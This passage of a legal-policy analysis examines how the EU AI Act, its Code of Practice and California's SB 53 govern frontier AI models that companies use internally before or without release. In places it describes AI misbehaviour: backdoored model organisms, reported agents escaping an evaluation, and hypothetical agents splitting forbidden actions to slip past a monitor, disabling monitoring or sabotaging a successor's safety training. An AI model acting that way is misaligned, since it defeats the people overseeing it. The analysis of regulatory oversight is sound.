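- **Scale.** Scientific research happens at laboratory scale, with measures to limit people's exposure to the substance. For AI, this would mean small experiments in a controlled environment.
- **Purpose.** Scientific research aims at experimentation, analysis or diagnosis. AI research would be product-oriented if it aimed to improve a company's products, the capabilities of its models or the process by which it trains them.

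He suggests that the law may be more lenient towards scientific research because an accident in a well-controlled experiment should do less harm.

Pistillo also raises objections to his own analogy. Some pure science is done on a very large scale. The Large Hadron Collider makes no product, but the ATLAS collaboration's paper announcing the discovery of the Higgs boson there had about 3,000 authors. Advanced AI might one day support projects of that size, and a limit on scale would then exclude some of the most valuable science. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, also sets no limit on scale when it describes scientific research.

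The purpose test has a different weakness, because basic findings end up in products. A model might devise and test a new way for networks to learn as general scientific research, and the company might then build its next generation of models on it. It is hard to say whether that research was product-oriented from the start. REACH does not appear to settle which test matters more when the two conflict.

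The one-tonne limit is the weakest part of the analogy because it has no obvious equivalent for AI. Training compute is a possible substitute, but a small model with access to production servers could do more damage than a large one in an isolated environment. "Controlled conditions" is a more useful idea, since a regulator can ask what a model can reach. However, a company may be wrong about how well it has isolated a model, as the Hugging Face incident showed.

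The GDPR describes scientific research broadly, including "technological development and demonstration" and privately funded work, so it is no better a guide to a project's purpose. If the AI Act used the same meaning, most product development would count as scientific, and Recital 25's distinction between the two would almost disappear. Judging a project by its aim when the company sets up the system would be more workable than judging it by how its findings are later used, though Meszaros and colleagues warn that even honest researchers often cannot tell in advance whether their work will have applications.

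### Four research projects

Safety researchers sometimes train a small model to misbehave so they can study the fault, and they call the result a "model organism". In one study that Pistillo cites, researchers gave models a hidden backdoor and then tested whether it survived safety training. A model trained from scratch for such a study is the clearest case for the exemption, because it passes both the scale test and the purpose test.

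The exemption is less certain to apply if the team starts with a copy of a commercial model. The team added the fault for scientific research, but the company developed the rest of the model for customers. The Commission also treats further training by the same provider as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the faulty copy might count as a later stage of the commercial model. That seems too strict for a copy that nobody will use outside the study.

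Commentators disagree about whether the Article 2(6) exemption would still apply if the faulty model were published. Wernick and Meding argue that the exemption covers putting a system into service but not placing it on the market, so a team that uploads its model for other researchers loses it. Meszaros and colleagues treat systems placed on the market solely for research as exempt. The wording supports Wernick and Meding's reading, but the disagreement does not affect a model that stays in-house.

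An interpretability model qualifies for the exemption almost as clearly as the first example. Interpretability researchers try to work out which computations inside a network produce its behaviour. Pistillo's example is a set of models that OpenAI trained with a design similar to that of the outdated GPT-2, forcing most of their weights to zero so that the computations were easier to separate. Such models are scientific instruments, and the exemption should still apply even if the findings later help the company debug its products. It would not extend to the company's main model merely because the same team also studies that model.

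According to Pistillo, product-oriented research includes making better use of the graphics processors that train models and developing new training methods that fix weaknesses in current systems. Article 2(6) therefore does not cover an agent that speeds up training code. Article 2(8) exempts only the model under development. The status of the agent's own model is disputed because it depends on Article 3(63) and on whether internal use counts as placing the model on the market.

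A general model used for both safety research and product work clearly fails the "sole purpose" test, so the company cannot claim the Article 2(6) exemption even while its safety team is using the model. The only real dispute, which arises under Pistillo's reading of the word "or", is whether the exemption covers a separate system that the safety team builds around the model.

### How broad the exemption should be

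The best argument for a broad exemption is that the Act's duties were written for product manufacturers and fit scientists badly. Recital 25 states that the Act "should not undermine research and development activity". Wernick and Meding argue that researchers lack the time, budget and expertise to comply, and that cautious legal departments will stop them from publishing models even where the Act allows it. They compare the Act to the GDPR, which caused significant difficulties for biomedical research. The European drug industry's federation makes a similar case. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, it considers AI systems "used solely for the purpose of medicines R&D" exempt.

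A narrow exemption could also hold back safety research. The most capable general models most need study, but they never meet the "sole purpose" test. A company might deny its safety researchers in Dublin access to its newest model until it had met the legal duties. Meszaros and colleagues warn that overly rigid enforcement could push research into countries with looser rules.

Much of this burden, however, comes from publication. Wernick and Meding mainly object that researchers may trigger the Act by uploading a model alongside a paper, which does not happen when a company keeps the model to itself. They also insist that the exemptions should not let commercial actors avoid providers' duties. Few internal research tools are likely to be high-risk systems, and the heavier duties on the most capable models fall on a few large companies. If those companies intend to release the model in the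 EU anyway, a narrow exemption mostly makes them comply earlier.

A broad exemption would also be easy to exploit. Meszaros and colleagues worry that companies will present commercial projects as research to delay compliance, and a frontier AI company could describe almost all of its technical work as research. Kwon and Casper consider Article 2(6) narrow, but still count the unclear boundary between exempt research and operational use as a gap in AI regulation. If "scientific" included AI research in general, the exemption could cover an agent built specifically to develop its own successors, one of the most concerning internal uses. For frontier companies, these points outweigh the case for a broad exemption, but they are much weaker for a university that wants to publish a model.

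Wernick and Meding want the EU to revise the Act or issue an authoritative interpretation. They cite the legal scholar Michèle Finck's 2025 article *In Search of the Lost Research Exemption* both for this recommendation and for the view that the scientific exemption is precarious in practice. In its late 2025 proposal to amend the Act, the Commission acknowledged that Articles 2(6) and 2(8) needed guidelines, but Wernick and Meding note that its main concern was medical AI. Guidelines focused on medical AI may not clarify when an AI company's research on its own models counts as scientific.

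## What the EU requires of a covered model before release

Lawyers still dispute whether the EU AI Act covers a model that its developer never releases. A separate question is what a company must do while a model it plans to release in Europe is still in-house. Pistillo warns against confusing the two. Even if the Act does not cover permanently internal models, a company can owe duties in March for a model that it will release in July.

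The Act covers the example model from 1 July at the latest, if one of the forty partner firms can use it in the Union. Some of the company's duties start more than six months earlier.

### Notifying the Commission

Article 52 gives developers two weeks to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk. The period starts when the model meets the condition for that class, usually by crossing 10^25 operations, or when "it becomes known that it will be met", whichever happens first. Recital 112 explains that training takes a lot of planning, including allocating computing resources in advance, so companies can know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold.

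The notification can therefore be due long before release. Suppose the example company settles on a budget of 3 × 10^26 operations on 1 December and starts training on 1 January. It knows once it sets the budget that the model will cross the threshold, so it must notify the Commission by 15 December, before the model exists. Even if it could claim not to know until the model crossed the threshold, it would gain little time, because a 90-day run at a steady pace would pass 10^25 operations after three days.

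The notification need only include the information that shows the model meets the condition, such as an estimate of its training compute. The Commission learns from it that a large model is in development, but not what the model can do or how the developer's staff will use it.

The duty to notify the Commission before release is best read as covering any company that intends to place the model on the Union market. On a strict reading, the duty falls only on a "provider", and a company that has only trained a model is not yet one. Nobody would then have to notify before release, and the words "will be met" would have almost no purpose. A company that intends to keep its model in-house could argue that it has nothing to notify, and whether it is right depends on whether its internal use counts as placing the model on the market.

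If the example company notified the Commission in December and then cancelled both the partner programme and the public launch, the Commission would know that the model existed but might never receive a report on its risks.

The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk without a notification. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, an alert from the panel of outside experts who advise the AI Office can lead to designation under Article 52. The panel needs a simple majority to send an alert. The criteria for designation include the number of parameters, the size of the dataset and the number of registered users. An in-house model would have few registered users, but it could still qualify on the other criteria. The harder part for the panel would be finding out about the model.

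### Assessing and reducing systemic risk

The main duties are in Article 55. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, it requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and secure the models against cyber and physical threats.

The wording of Article 55 covers the period before release, because providers must assess risks from a model's "development" as well as from its market placement and use. Recital 114 calls for evaluations "in particular prior to its first placing on the market" and for appropriate measures throughout the model's lifecycle. Under the Commission's guidelines, that lifecycle begins when the large pretraining run starts, which for the example model is 1 January.

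Article 2(8) exempts development, and under Recital 97 the obligations for models begin when a model is placed on the market. Both suggest that a model is not subject to these obligations before then.

One way to reconcile these provisions is to read the duties as taking effect at release. By 1 July, the example company must have evaluated its model and dealt with the risks from its development. If it skipped this work in the spring, it is in breach from 1 July, and the AI Office can then ask what it did in March. A stricter reading would make the duties binding in March, so that the AI Office could step in before anyone outside the company had access. This reading fits the word "development" better but is hard to reconcile with Article 2(8), at least until the company starts using the model for work rather than only testing it.

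The choice matters most for a model whose danger lies in its internal use. If the duties apply to development only retroactively, once the model is released, the AI Office can penalise a company for careless development but can do little to stop it in time. A company that never releases the model might not be answerable at all.

### What the Code adds during development

The Code of Practice is clearer about timing. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) describes model evaluations as "integral along the entire model lifecycle", and Pistillo notes that one of its recitals expressly includes development before a model reaches the market. The chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, not to AI systems, but signatories must take account of the systems into which a model may be integrated.

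Measure 1.2 sets out two levels of assessment. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes the lighter one as streamlined evaluations, such as automated tests, at "designated trigger points". A company can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, who has access, or what the model has permission to do. The full assessment has four steps:

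1. Identify the systemic risks.
2. Analyse each of them.
3. Decide whether they are acceptable.
4. If they are not, add safeguards and start again.

A signatory must complete the full assessment before it places the model on the market. Until then, the lighter tests may be enough, unless their results show that more thorough testing is needed. The example company could make its April rollout a trigger point, because access then grows from 50 researchers to the whole staff. It could instead choose a compute milestone in February and run no new tests in April. Under the Code, the company makes this choice and has to justify it.

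Measure 4.2 is the provision most directly relevant to internal deployment. It allows signatories to continue developing a model, put it on the market or use it only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. Pistillo points out that the Code's glossary defines use as "use of the model by the Signatory or other actors", which includes a company's own use. A signatory that finds the risks unacceptable should therefore not let its staff keep using the model while it postpones the launch.

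This could matter for versions with fewer safeguards. Suppose the example company's tests in April show that the model could give serious help with cyberattacks. The version for partners will refuse such requests, but researchers use a helpful-only version that complies with them. The company might reasonably find the risk acceptable for the partner version but not for the internal one. Measure 4.2 would then require it to restrict the researchers' access or add another safeguard before they continue.

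Letting each company decide what risk is acceptable weakens the requirement. Measure 4.1 limits their discretion somewhat. According to the Future of Life Institute, companies must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that none of their models has reached, and must leave a safety margin for errors such as tests that don't reveal everything a model can do. But a company with lenient tiers can comply with Measure 4.2 and still run a model that another company would have paused.

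The Code's security duties also apply to models kept in-house. A signatory must protect a model until it securely deletes the parameters or publishes them for anyone to download. Releasing the model through a chatbot or programming interface does not end the duty, because the company still holds the parameters.

### The capability to automate AI research

Appendix 1.3 of the Code lists a model's "capabilities to automate AI research and development" among the sources of systemic risk. Recital 110 of the Act similarly mentions risks from models "training other models". Pistillo concludes that if the Act covers internal models, signatories will have to evaluate them for this capability. He thinks this could be especially important because the models companies use for AI research are internal.

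The appendix treats the capability as a source of risk, not as a risk in itself. Appendix 1.4 lists the risks that every signatory of the Code must assess, including loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. A company would not have to stop merely because its model was good at research, but it would have to consider whether that ability makes loss of control more likely, for example by letting the model weaken the safety training of its successor.

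The Code also does not set a level at which the capability becomes serious. Companies set their own levels, and Pistillo collects several from their 2025 safety policies. Anthropic's level is a model that could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher" at the company. Google DeepMind's highest level is a model that could automate the work of any team at Google focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. A model could well reach Anthropic's level before Google DeepMind's highest, so the two companies might judge the same model differently.

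The example company's agent starts work on the next model on 1 May. By then, a careful signatory would have tested how much the agent speeds up research and decided whether the resulting risks were acceptable. The AI Office would not normally see the test or the decision until July.

### The Framework and the Model Report

Signatories give the AI Office two main documents about systemic risk. The Safety and Security Framework describes the company's general procedures, and the Model Report describes a particular model and explains why the company considers its risks acceptable. The company submits the Framework before release, but the Model Report is due only when it places the model on the market.

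The law firm Kennedys describes the Framework as covering all models "being developed, on the market and/or being used", so it covers in-house models. Its contents are more general and, according to the Future of Life Institute, include the trigger points for evaluations, the risk tiers, the planned safeguards for each tier and the people responsible. The company must also forecast in the Framework when its models will pass the highest risk tier they have reached so far. This forecast may be the most useful part for a regulator interested in unreleased models, since it gives some warning of a jump in capability. But the company need not say which model it expects to make the jump, or whether staff already use it.

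The company must confirm the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before launch. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. A company that already sells such models will normally have a Framework and only need to keep it up to date.

The table shows what the AI Office receives for the example model, assuming the company has signed the chapter, notifies the Commission on the last permitted day and has no earlier Framework. It leaves out serious incidents, which have their own reporting rules.

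| Date | Event | What the company must do | What the AI Office receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 December | Two weeks after the company sets the compute budget | Notify the Commission | A notification with a compute estimate |
| 12 January | Four weeks after notification | Confirm the Framework | The Framework, within five business days |
| 1 March | 50 researchers get a snapshot | Run lighter evaluations at its chosen trigger points | Nothing routine |
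| 1 April | All staff get the agent | Allow use only if the risks are acceptable | Nothing routine |
| 1 May | The agent starts work on the successor | As in April, taking account of its research ability | Nothing routine |
| 1 July | Forty partners get access | Finish the full risk assessment | The Model Report |

The Code lets a signatory acting in good faith deliver the full Model Report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim version at launch.

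Some of what the AI Office missed in the spring should appear in the Model Report. Measure 7.1 requires a description of how the company has used the model, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". The example company would therefore have to tell the AI Office on 1 July that its agent had been helping to build the successor, work that began two months earlier. The AI Office could still ask for details, because signatories must keep records of their risk management for at least ten years.

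Measure 7.3 requires the company to describe, at a high level, the techniques and assets it intends to use to develop the model further over the next six months, including "the use of other AI models and/or AI systems". If an unreleased model will help train the next version of the released one, the description given to the AI Office should mention it. But that description might be only a sentence or two, and the unreleased model would not get its own report.

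After launch, Measure 7.6 requires the company to update its report on the model when it has reason to think that its justification for accepting the risks no longer holds. A material change in the model's capabilities, its use or the systems around it can be enough. If the example company let the agent launch training runs without approval in August, for instance, it might have to update the report even though customers would notice no difference. The company must finish the update before a deliberate change reaches the market, but it has a reasonable time to finish if the change stays in-house. Companies must also generally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, but only for models already on the market.

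The Code's duties during development are therefore much stronger than its reporting requirements. A signatory should be testing a model and deciding whether to use it from the first weeks of training, but nobody outside the company has the information to check this until it releases the model. If the example model never reaches the market, the AI Office may have only the notification and the Framework.

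### Companies that have not signed

Besides OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, the signatories include Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral, according to the European Commission's list.

Meta, which has not signed the Code, has the same duties under Article 55 but must show another way that it meets them. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing a company's measures with those in the Code. It also warns companies outside the Code to expect more requests for information and for access to their models, since the AI Office will know less about how they work.

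Article 55 allows providers to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance, but reserves the presumption of conformity for harmonised standards, the formal technical standards that EU bodies adopt. The Code also states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. CSET's description of the benefit of signing the Code as a "presumption of conformity", with less paperwork and more legal certainty, is therefore probably too strong.

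For in-house models, signing changes a company's internal duties more than its paperwork. Measure 4.2 commits signatories not to use a model with unacceptable risks. A non-signatory could argue that the Act contains no such rule, and that a company's duty to mitigate risks from "use" begins only when the model is placed on the market.

### Powers since August 2026

Until 2 August 2026, the AI Office depended on companies' cooperation. It can now use four provisions of the Act:

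- Article 91 lets it demand documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose model.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself, if the documents are insufficient or if it needs to investigate systemic risks. It can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.
- Article 93 lets it request safeguards, or require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
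- Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A recent implementing regulation, in force since 10 August, sets the practical rules for inspections. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarises the regulation, which covers how providers must grant access, how the Commission selects independent experts, and how companies can respond before being fined.

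The news report *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes the Commission as able to "evaluate models before release". That is plausible for a model whose developer has notified the Commission and is about to launch it. But Articles 91 to 93 concern providers of general-purpose models, and a company could argue that it is not yet the provider of a model it has not released. This argument is weaker for a company such as OpenAI, which already provides other models in Europe and whose Framework must cover models in development. The AI Office can at least ask such a company whether it follows its Framework.

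The strongest remedies also fit in-house models badly. On 11 September, when asked about the incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* ("EU threatens AI providers with model recall"). A recall takes a model away from customers, so it does nothing about a model that only the developer's staff use, and the company could keep using a recalled model in-house. The power to request safeguards is more relevant to internal use, because a safeguard can limit what the model may do on the company's own servers.

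The AI Office has few people for this work. In July its evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Earlier in the year, Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. A team of this size can investigate a few models in depth, but for the rest it will have to rely mostly on companies' documents, which contain the least detail about models before release.

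### The first requests for information

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in Europe, writes that the AI Office's requests of 24 August, titled "Simple request for information", were less simple than the title suggested. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their duties under Article 55.

Two days later the Commission's Henna Virkkunen described the requests in an interview with Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, "EU asks AI developers to detail their security practices"). She did not name the recipients but confirmed that they included some developers of the "most advanced" models. The Commission asked how these companies protect their models from theft by people or by an AI. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations,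 and how they monitor use once a model is publicly available. More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright.

Virkkunen did not mention unreleased models or internal use in that interview. She described monitoring after release, which would not cover in-house use by staff. The question about theft could apply to any model on a company's servers, but its purpose is to prevent theft, not to find out what the company does with the model.

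The requests seem to come closest to covering internal use when they ask about containment. According to *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel on 9 October that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. This matters for models in testing, such as those that escaped from OpenAI's evaluation in July, but a company could answer fully without revealing which unreleased models its staff use, how many people have access or whether the models are working on their successors.

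OpenAI may resist answering even this question, because lawyers quoted in the coverage argue that the research exemption puts testing outside the Act. That argument is better suited to disputing whether OpenAI broke the rules during a test than to justifying a refusal to answer. Stan notes that refusing a request for information can itself lead to a fine. Euractiv describes a slower process, in which the Commission sends a second request and can fine the company if it still doesn't reply.

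The European Commission has shown some interest in AI systems that build other AI systems. Its page on the Scientific Panel describes the 9 October meeting as a special one on loss-of-control incidents, how far people can monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, where AI systems help create more capable successors. The AI Office could follow up by asking companies that have signed the Code for the information that Measure 7.1 requires at launch, but months earlier.

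## California's SB 53 and the meaning of internal use

Unlike the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 mentions internal use directly. A large frontier developer must explain publicly how it manages the risks of using its own models and send the state confidential summaries of its assessments of those risks. These duties apply even to models the developer never releases. But the statute does not define "internal use", "extensively" or "third party", and it lets each developer set much of its own timetable.

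### Deployment and catastrophic risk

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as enacted, a company deploys a model when it gives a third party access, even if that third party is a single customer. Giving the model to ten thousand employees does not count as deployment.

The definition of catastrophic risk does not depend on access. A risk counts if it is foreseeable and material, and if the developer's own "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model would play a significant part in a disaster on a certain scale. That scale is death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which a frontier model does at least one of these things:

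- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Since the definition lists "use" separately from "deployment", it must cover some use that is not deployment, most obviously use by the developer's own staff. The word "storage" extends the definition to a model that nobody is running, such as one whose weights a thief could copy from a server.

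The wording also seems to cover harm that one model causes through another. The developer's use of "a frontier model" must contribute to an incident involving "a frontier model", but the text does not require the two to be the same model. Suppose the example company's agent hides a flaw in its successor's safety training, and the successor later carries out a devastating cyberattack. The company's use of the agent could have contributed materially to the damage, though a court would still ask whether the risk was foreseeable.

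The threshold is high, however. An internal agent that deletes a codebase or leaks customer records would cause far less than $1 billion in damage, and a fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes risks from information that is publicly available in a similar form.

### What a framework must cover

Section 22757.12(a) requires a large frontier developer to write, implement, comply with and publish a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten topics, four of which are especially relevant to models kept in-house:

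- **(a)(4):** reviewing risk assessments and safeguards when the company decides whether to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally".
- **(a)(6):** updating the framework, including the criteria that trigger an update.
- **(a)(7):** protecting "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer.
- **(a)(10):** assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including from models that circumvent oversight.

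The last of these, (a)(10), is the broadest. Suppose the example company logs every command its coding agent runs and uses a second model to flag suspicious ones. The agent might learn to split a forbidden action into steps that each look harmless. The company has to explain in its framework how it would assess and manage that kind of risk. Because (a)(10) does not include the word "extensively", the company cannot avoid the topic by arguing that only a few people use the model.

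SB 53 requires developers to describe their approach but sets no standard for it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), explains that developers need only say "whether and how" they assess and manage these risks. "Whether" may understate the requirement, because the statute requires a framework to describe how the company approaches all ten topics. But the statute has no equivalent to Measure 4.2 of the EU's Code of Practice, which bars signatories from using a model whose risks they find unacceptable. A California developer faces that restriction only if it writes one into its framework, which it must then follow.

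Under (a)(6), each company also writes its own criteria for updates. The example company could promise to revise its framework whenever a model begins to do most of the work of developing its successor, or only when the law changes. Either way, it must review the framework at least once a year, and within 30 days of making a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification.

The framework must also explain how the company decides when it has modified a model enough to need a new transparency report. This matters only for models that outsiders receive, so the company could retrain an internal version every week, or remove its safeguards, without publishing a report.

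### Confidential summaries and public reports

Subdivision (d) requires a large frontier developer to send OES a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer sets and communicates to OES in writing.

The duty applies to assessments that the company has made. Subdivision (d) doesn't itself require an assessment of each model, although a company that promised one in its framework must carry it out. The subdivision also doesn't list what a summary must contain. The example company might describe the risks of "our current internal models" without stating how many there are, when staff began using them or whether any of them is being used to help build a successor.

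A company could offer to report within two weeks of giving a new model to all staff, which would give OES more information than a quarterly summary. It could also propose to report only once a year. The default of three months suggests that a much longer gap needs a good reason. But the statute gives OES no express power to reject a schedule, so the Attorney General would probably have to persuade a court that the schedule was unreasonable.

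Subdivision (c) requires a public transparency report only when a company deploys a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large frontier developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results, and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. A company may put all this information in a system card.

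| Document | When it is due | Who can read it | Does it cover a model that is never released? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Continuously, with a yearly review | Anyone | Yes, in general terms |
| Internal-use summary | Every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | State personnel with a need to know | Yes, if the developer has assessed the risk |
| Transparency report | At or before deployment | Anyone | No |

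It is unclear whether a transparency report must also cover the months before release. Read literally, subdivision (c) requires summaries of all assessments of catastrophic risk "from the frontier model" under the framework, which could include assessments of the model's internal use. But according to the Assembly committee, amendments in September 2025 removed risk assessments for internal models from public disclosure and required summaries to be sent to OES instead. A company could reasonably rely on that history to leave assessments of internal use out of its public report.

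### When internal use becomes extensive

The word "extensively" determines when a company must carry out the review it describes under (a)(4). How extensively a model is used can be measured in at least three ways: by how many people use it, how much work it does, or what it can affect.

On 1 March, 50 of the example company's researchers get a snapshot of the model. They are a small part of a large company, and if they only test the model, the use is hardly extensive by any measure. If each of them instead runs a hundred copies overnight to do real experiments, 5,000 agents are at work, and the use looks extensive by the amount of work, though not by the number of users.

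The rollout to all staff on 1 April is extensive use on almost any reading, so the company should have reviewed its assessments and safeguards before then. When the agent starts work on its successor on 1 May, the company could argue that it needs no second review, because (a)(4) refers to the decision to use the model extensively, which it made in April, and not to each new purpose.

Suppose instead that the company skips the April rollout and gives the agent only to the 30 people building the successor. Judged by the number of users, this use would probably need no review, although it may be the most dangerous of all. In ordinary English, "extensively" refers to how much or how widely people use something, which favours the company. But SB 53 directs courts to construe it liberally "to effectuate its purposes", and its main purpose is to manage catastrophic risk, which favours a wider reading.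 I expect a court would count how much work the agents do, but it might not consider how dangerous that work is.

Internal use can also grow without any clear decision. For example, a model first given to fifty researchers might have two hundred users within a month because colleagues ask for access, and by then it is a standard tool. A careful framework would address this by setting a fixed trigger, such as a number of users, an amount of computing power or access to the code that trains other models. A company that publishes such a trigger must comply with it.

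California's current review of SB 53 may not settle the meaning of "internal use". The law requires the California Department of Technology to recommend updates to three definitions by 1 January 2027. On its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department invites comments on "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but does not list "extensively" or "internal use".

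### What OES could know, and when

Suppose the example company follows the three-month default and sends its summaries on the last day of March, June and September. For the table, suppose also that it has assessed each use by the time the next summary is due.

| Date | Event | What OES could learn | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 50 researchers get the snapshot | Nothing yet | Nothing on this model |
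| 31 March | Summary due | Risks from the researchers' use, if it counts as use | Nothing |
| 1 April | All staff get the agent | Nothing yet | Nothing |
| 1 May | The agent starts work on the successor | Nothing yet | Nothing |
| 30 June | Summary due | Risks from company-wide use and work on the successor | Nothing |
| 1 July | Forty partners get access | The public report | The transparency report |
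| 30 September | Summary due | Risks from internal use over the summer | Nothing new |

OES learns about the April rollout almost three months after it happens and one day before the public report. If the company cancels both the partner programme and the public launch, the summaries continue but the transparency report never appears. OES would then be the only outside body with regular information about the model.

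If a developer releases a model soon after its staff start using it, the summary can be late as well as secret. Suppose staff get the model on 3 April and partners get it on 15 May. The whole internal phase falls between two reporting dates, and the first summary to cover it arrives on 30 June, more than six weeks after release. OES would first learn of the model from the company's website, at the same time as the public.

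Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available internally for at least six weeks before its announcement, so a six-week internal phase is realistic. If reporting dates are 13 weeks apart and internal rollouts start at random times, a phase of that length has a 7 in 13 chance (about 54 percent) of falling entirely between reporting dates. With summaries every six months, the chance rises to 20 in 26 (about 77 percent).

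SB 53's quarterly summaries are better suited to models that stay in-house for a long time. For a model on its way to release, the Office of Emergency Services (OES) would need a notice when staff first get access, which the law doesn't require.

The start of the table also has a gap, because testing may not count as "use". The definition of catastrophic risk lists development and use separately, but subdivision (d) mentions only risk from internal use. A company could argue that running a model in an evaluation is part of its development. The summaries would then leave out risks from the evaluation, even if the model had broad access to computers and could escape. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face began in such an evaluation.

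A regulator could argue that people use a model whenever they run it, and the instruction to construe the law liberally supports that. Anthropic, in endorsing the bill, described the summaries as covering "the use of internally-deployed models", but that wording doesn't settle what counts as use. The commentator Alex Goryachev reports that OpenAI asked California lawmakers in August to extend monitoring to models still in training and evaluation. If so, OpenAI seems to think the current law leaves much of training and evaluation uncovered.

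### Confidentiality, redactions and penalties

OES must limit access to reports on internal use to "personnel with a specific need to know". The reports are also exempt from the California Public Records Act, so journalists and researchers can't get them through a records request. The legislature's stated reason is that the reports may contain information that could threaten public safety if disclosed. That concern is reasonable for a document describing how a model evaded its monitors, but it doesn't explain why the number of reports, or the names of the companies that sent them, should be secret.

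The rules on sharing and review make the summaries more isolated than incident reports:

- OES and the Attorney General may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. The provision does not mention internal-use summaries.
- OES must review the incident reports that developers submit. The statute has no matching instruction to review the summaries.
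- From 2027 OES must produce an annual report with anonymised information about incidents. It need not include anything about internal use.

The Attorney General's lawyers might qualify as personnel with a need to know, since they can sue a company that fails to send a compliant summary. But the text doesn't name them, and if OES keeps the summaries within a small team, the lawyers may have little reason to suspect a breach.

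Companies can redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. This permission covers only published documents, not the summaries sent to OES. This limit may make little difference, because companies write the summaries themselves and can leave details out.

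The rule against false statements limits such omissions. A frontier developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not mislead anyone about its compliance with its framework. Neither prohibition is limited to public statements, so both should apply to the summaries. If a company wrote that its monitoring worked well but omitted that the agent had repeatedly disabled it, the summary could be misleading even if every sentence was true. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

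A large frontier developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. According to the Assembly committee, the September amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. For a company with revenue just above the $500 million threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Several violations could cost more, but the statute does not explain how to count them, so a summary that is 90 days late might be one violation or many.

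### Contractors, affiliates and evaluators

Under SB 53, a company that makes a model available to a third party for that party's own use has deployed it and must publish a report. The law doesn't define "third party", which makes it hard to classify people who are neither ordinary employees nor customers.

A contractor working on a company's projects under its direction is better treated as internal, even though she is a separate person or firm and could literally be a third party. Large technology companies rely heavily on contractors, so if giving one a login counted as deployment, almost no model would remain in internal use for long, and subdivision (d) would have little to cover. OpenAI's security rules similarly define personnel as "employees and contractors". A consulting firm that also uses the model for its own clients, however, is a third party on any reading.

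Affiliates are a harder case because SB 53 doesn't indicate whether they are third parties. It defines an affiliate as a person or company that controls the developer, is under its control, or shares a controlling owner with it, and this definition matters for the revenue threshold. Suppose the example company's Dublin staff work for an Irish subsidiary. On a strict reading, the subsidiary is a third party, so the company deploys the model on 1 April, when those staff get the agent, and owes a public report three months before any partner has access. This structure is realistic, since OpenAI has both OpenAI OpCo LLC in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited.

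A report at that point would be useful, but the legislature is unlikely to have meant the duty to depend on which company employs the Dublin engineers. A rule that no affiliate is ever a third party would be worse, because a conglomerate could then use a model throughout its car, media and rocket businesses without publishing a report. One solution is to ask whose work the model is doing. The Dublin engineers' use would then be internal because they are helping to build the developer's products, while a sister company that sells cars would be a third party because it uses the model for its own business. The text does not require this test, but it would keep both terms meaningful.

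The exclusion for outside evaluators covers only access mainly for "developing or evaluating the frontier model". The word "the" limits it to work on the model that the outsider receives. An outside firm that uses the agent to help build the agent's successor is developing a different model, so the exclusion doesn't apply. The company would have to argue instead that the firm is not a third party.

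### The frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI

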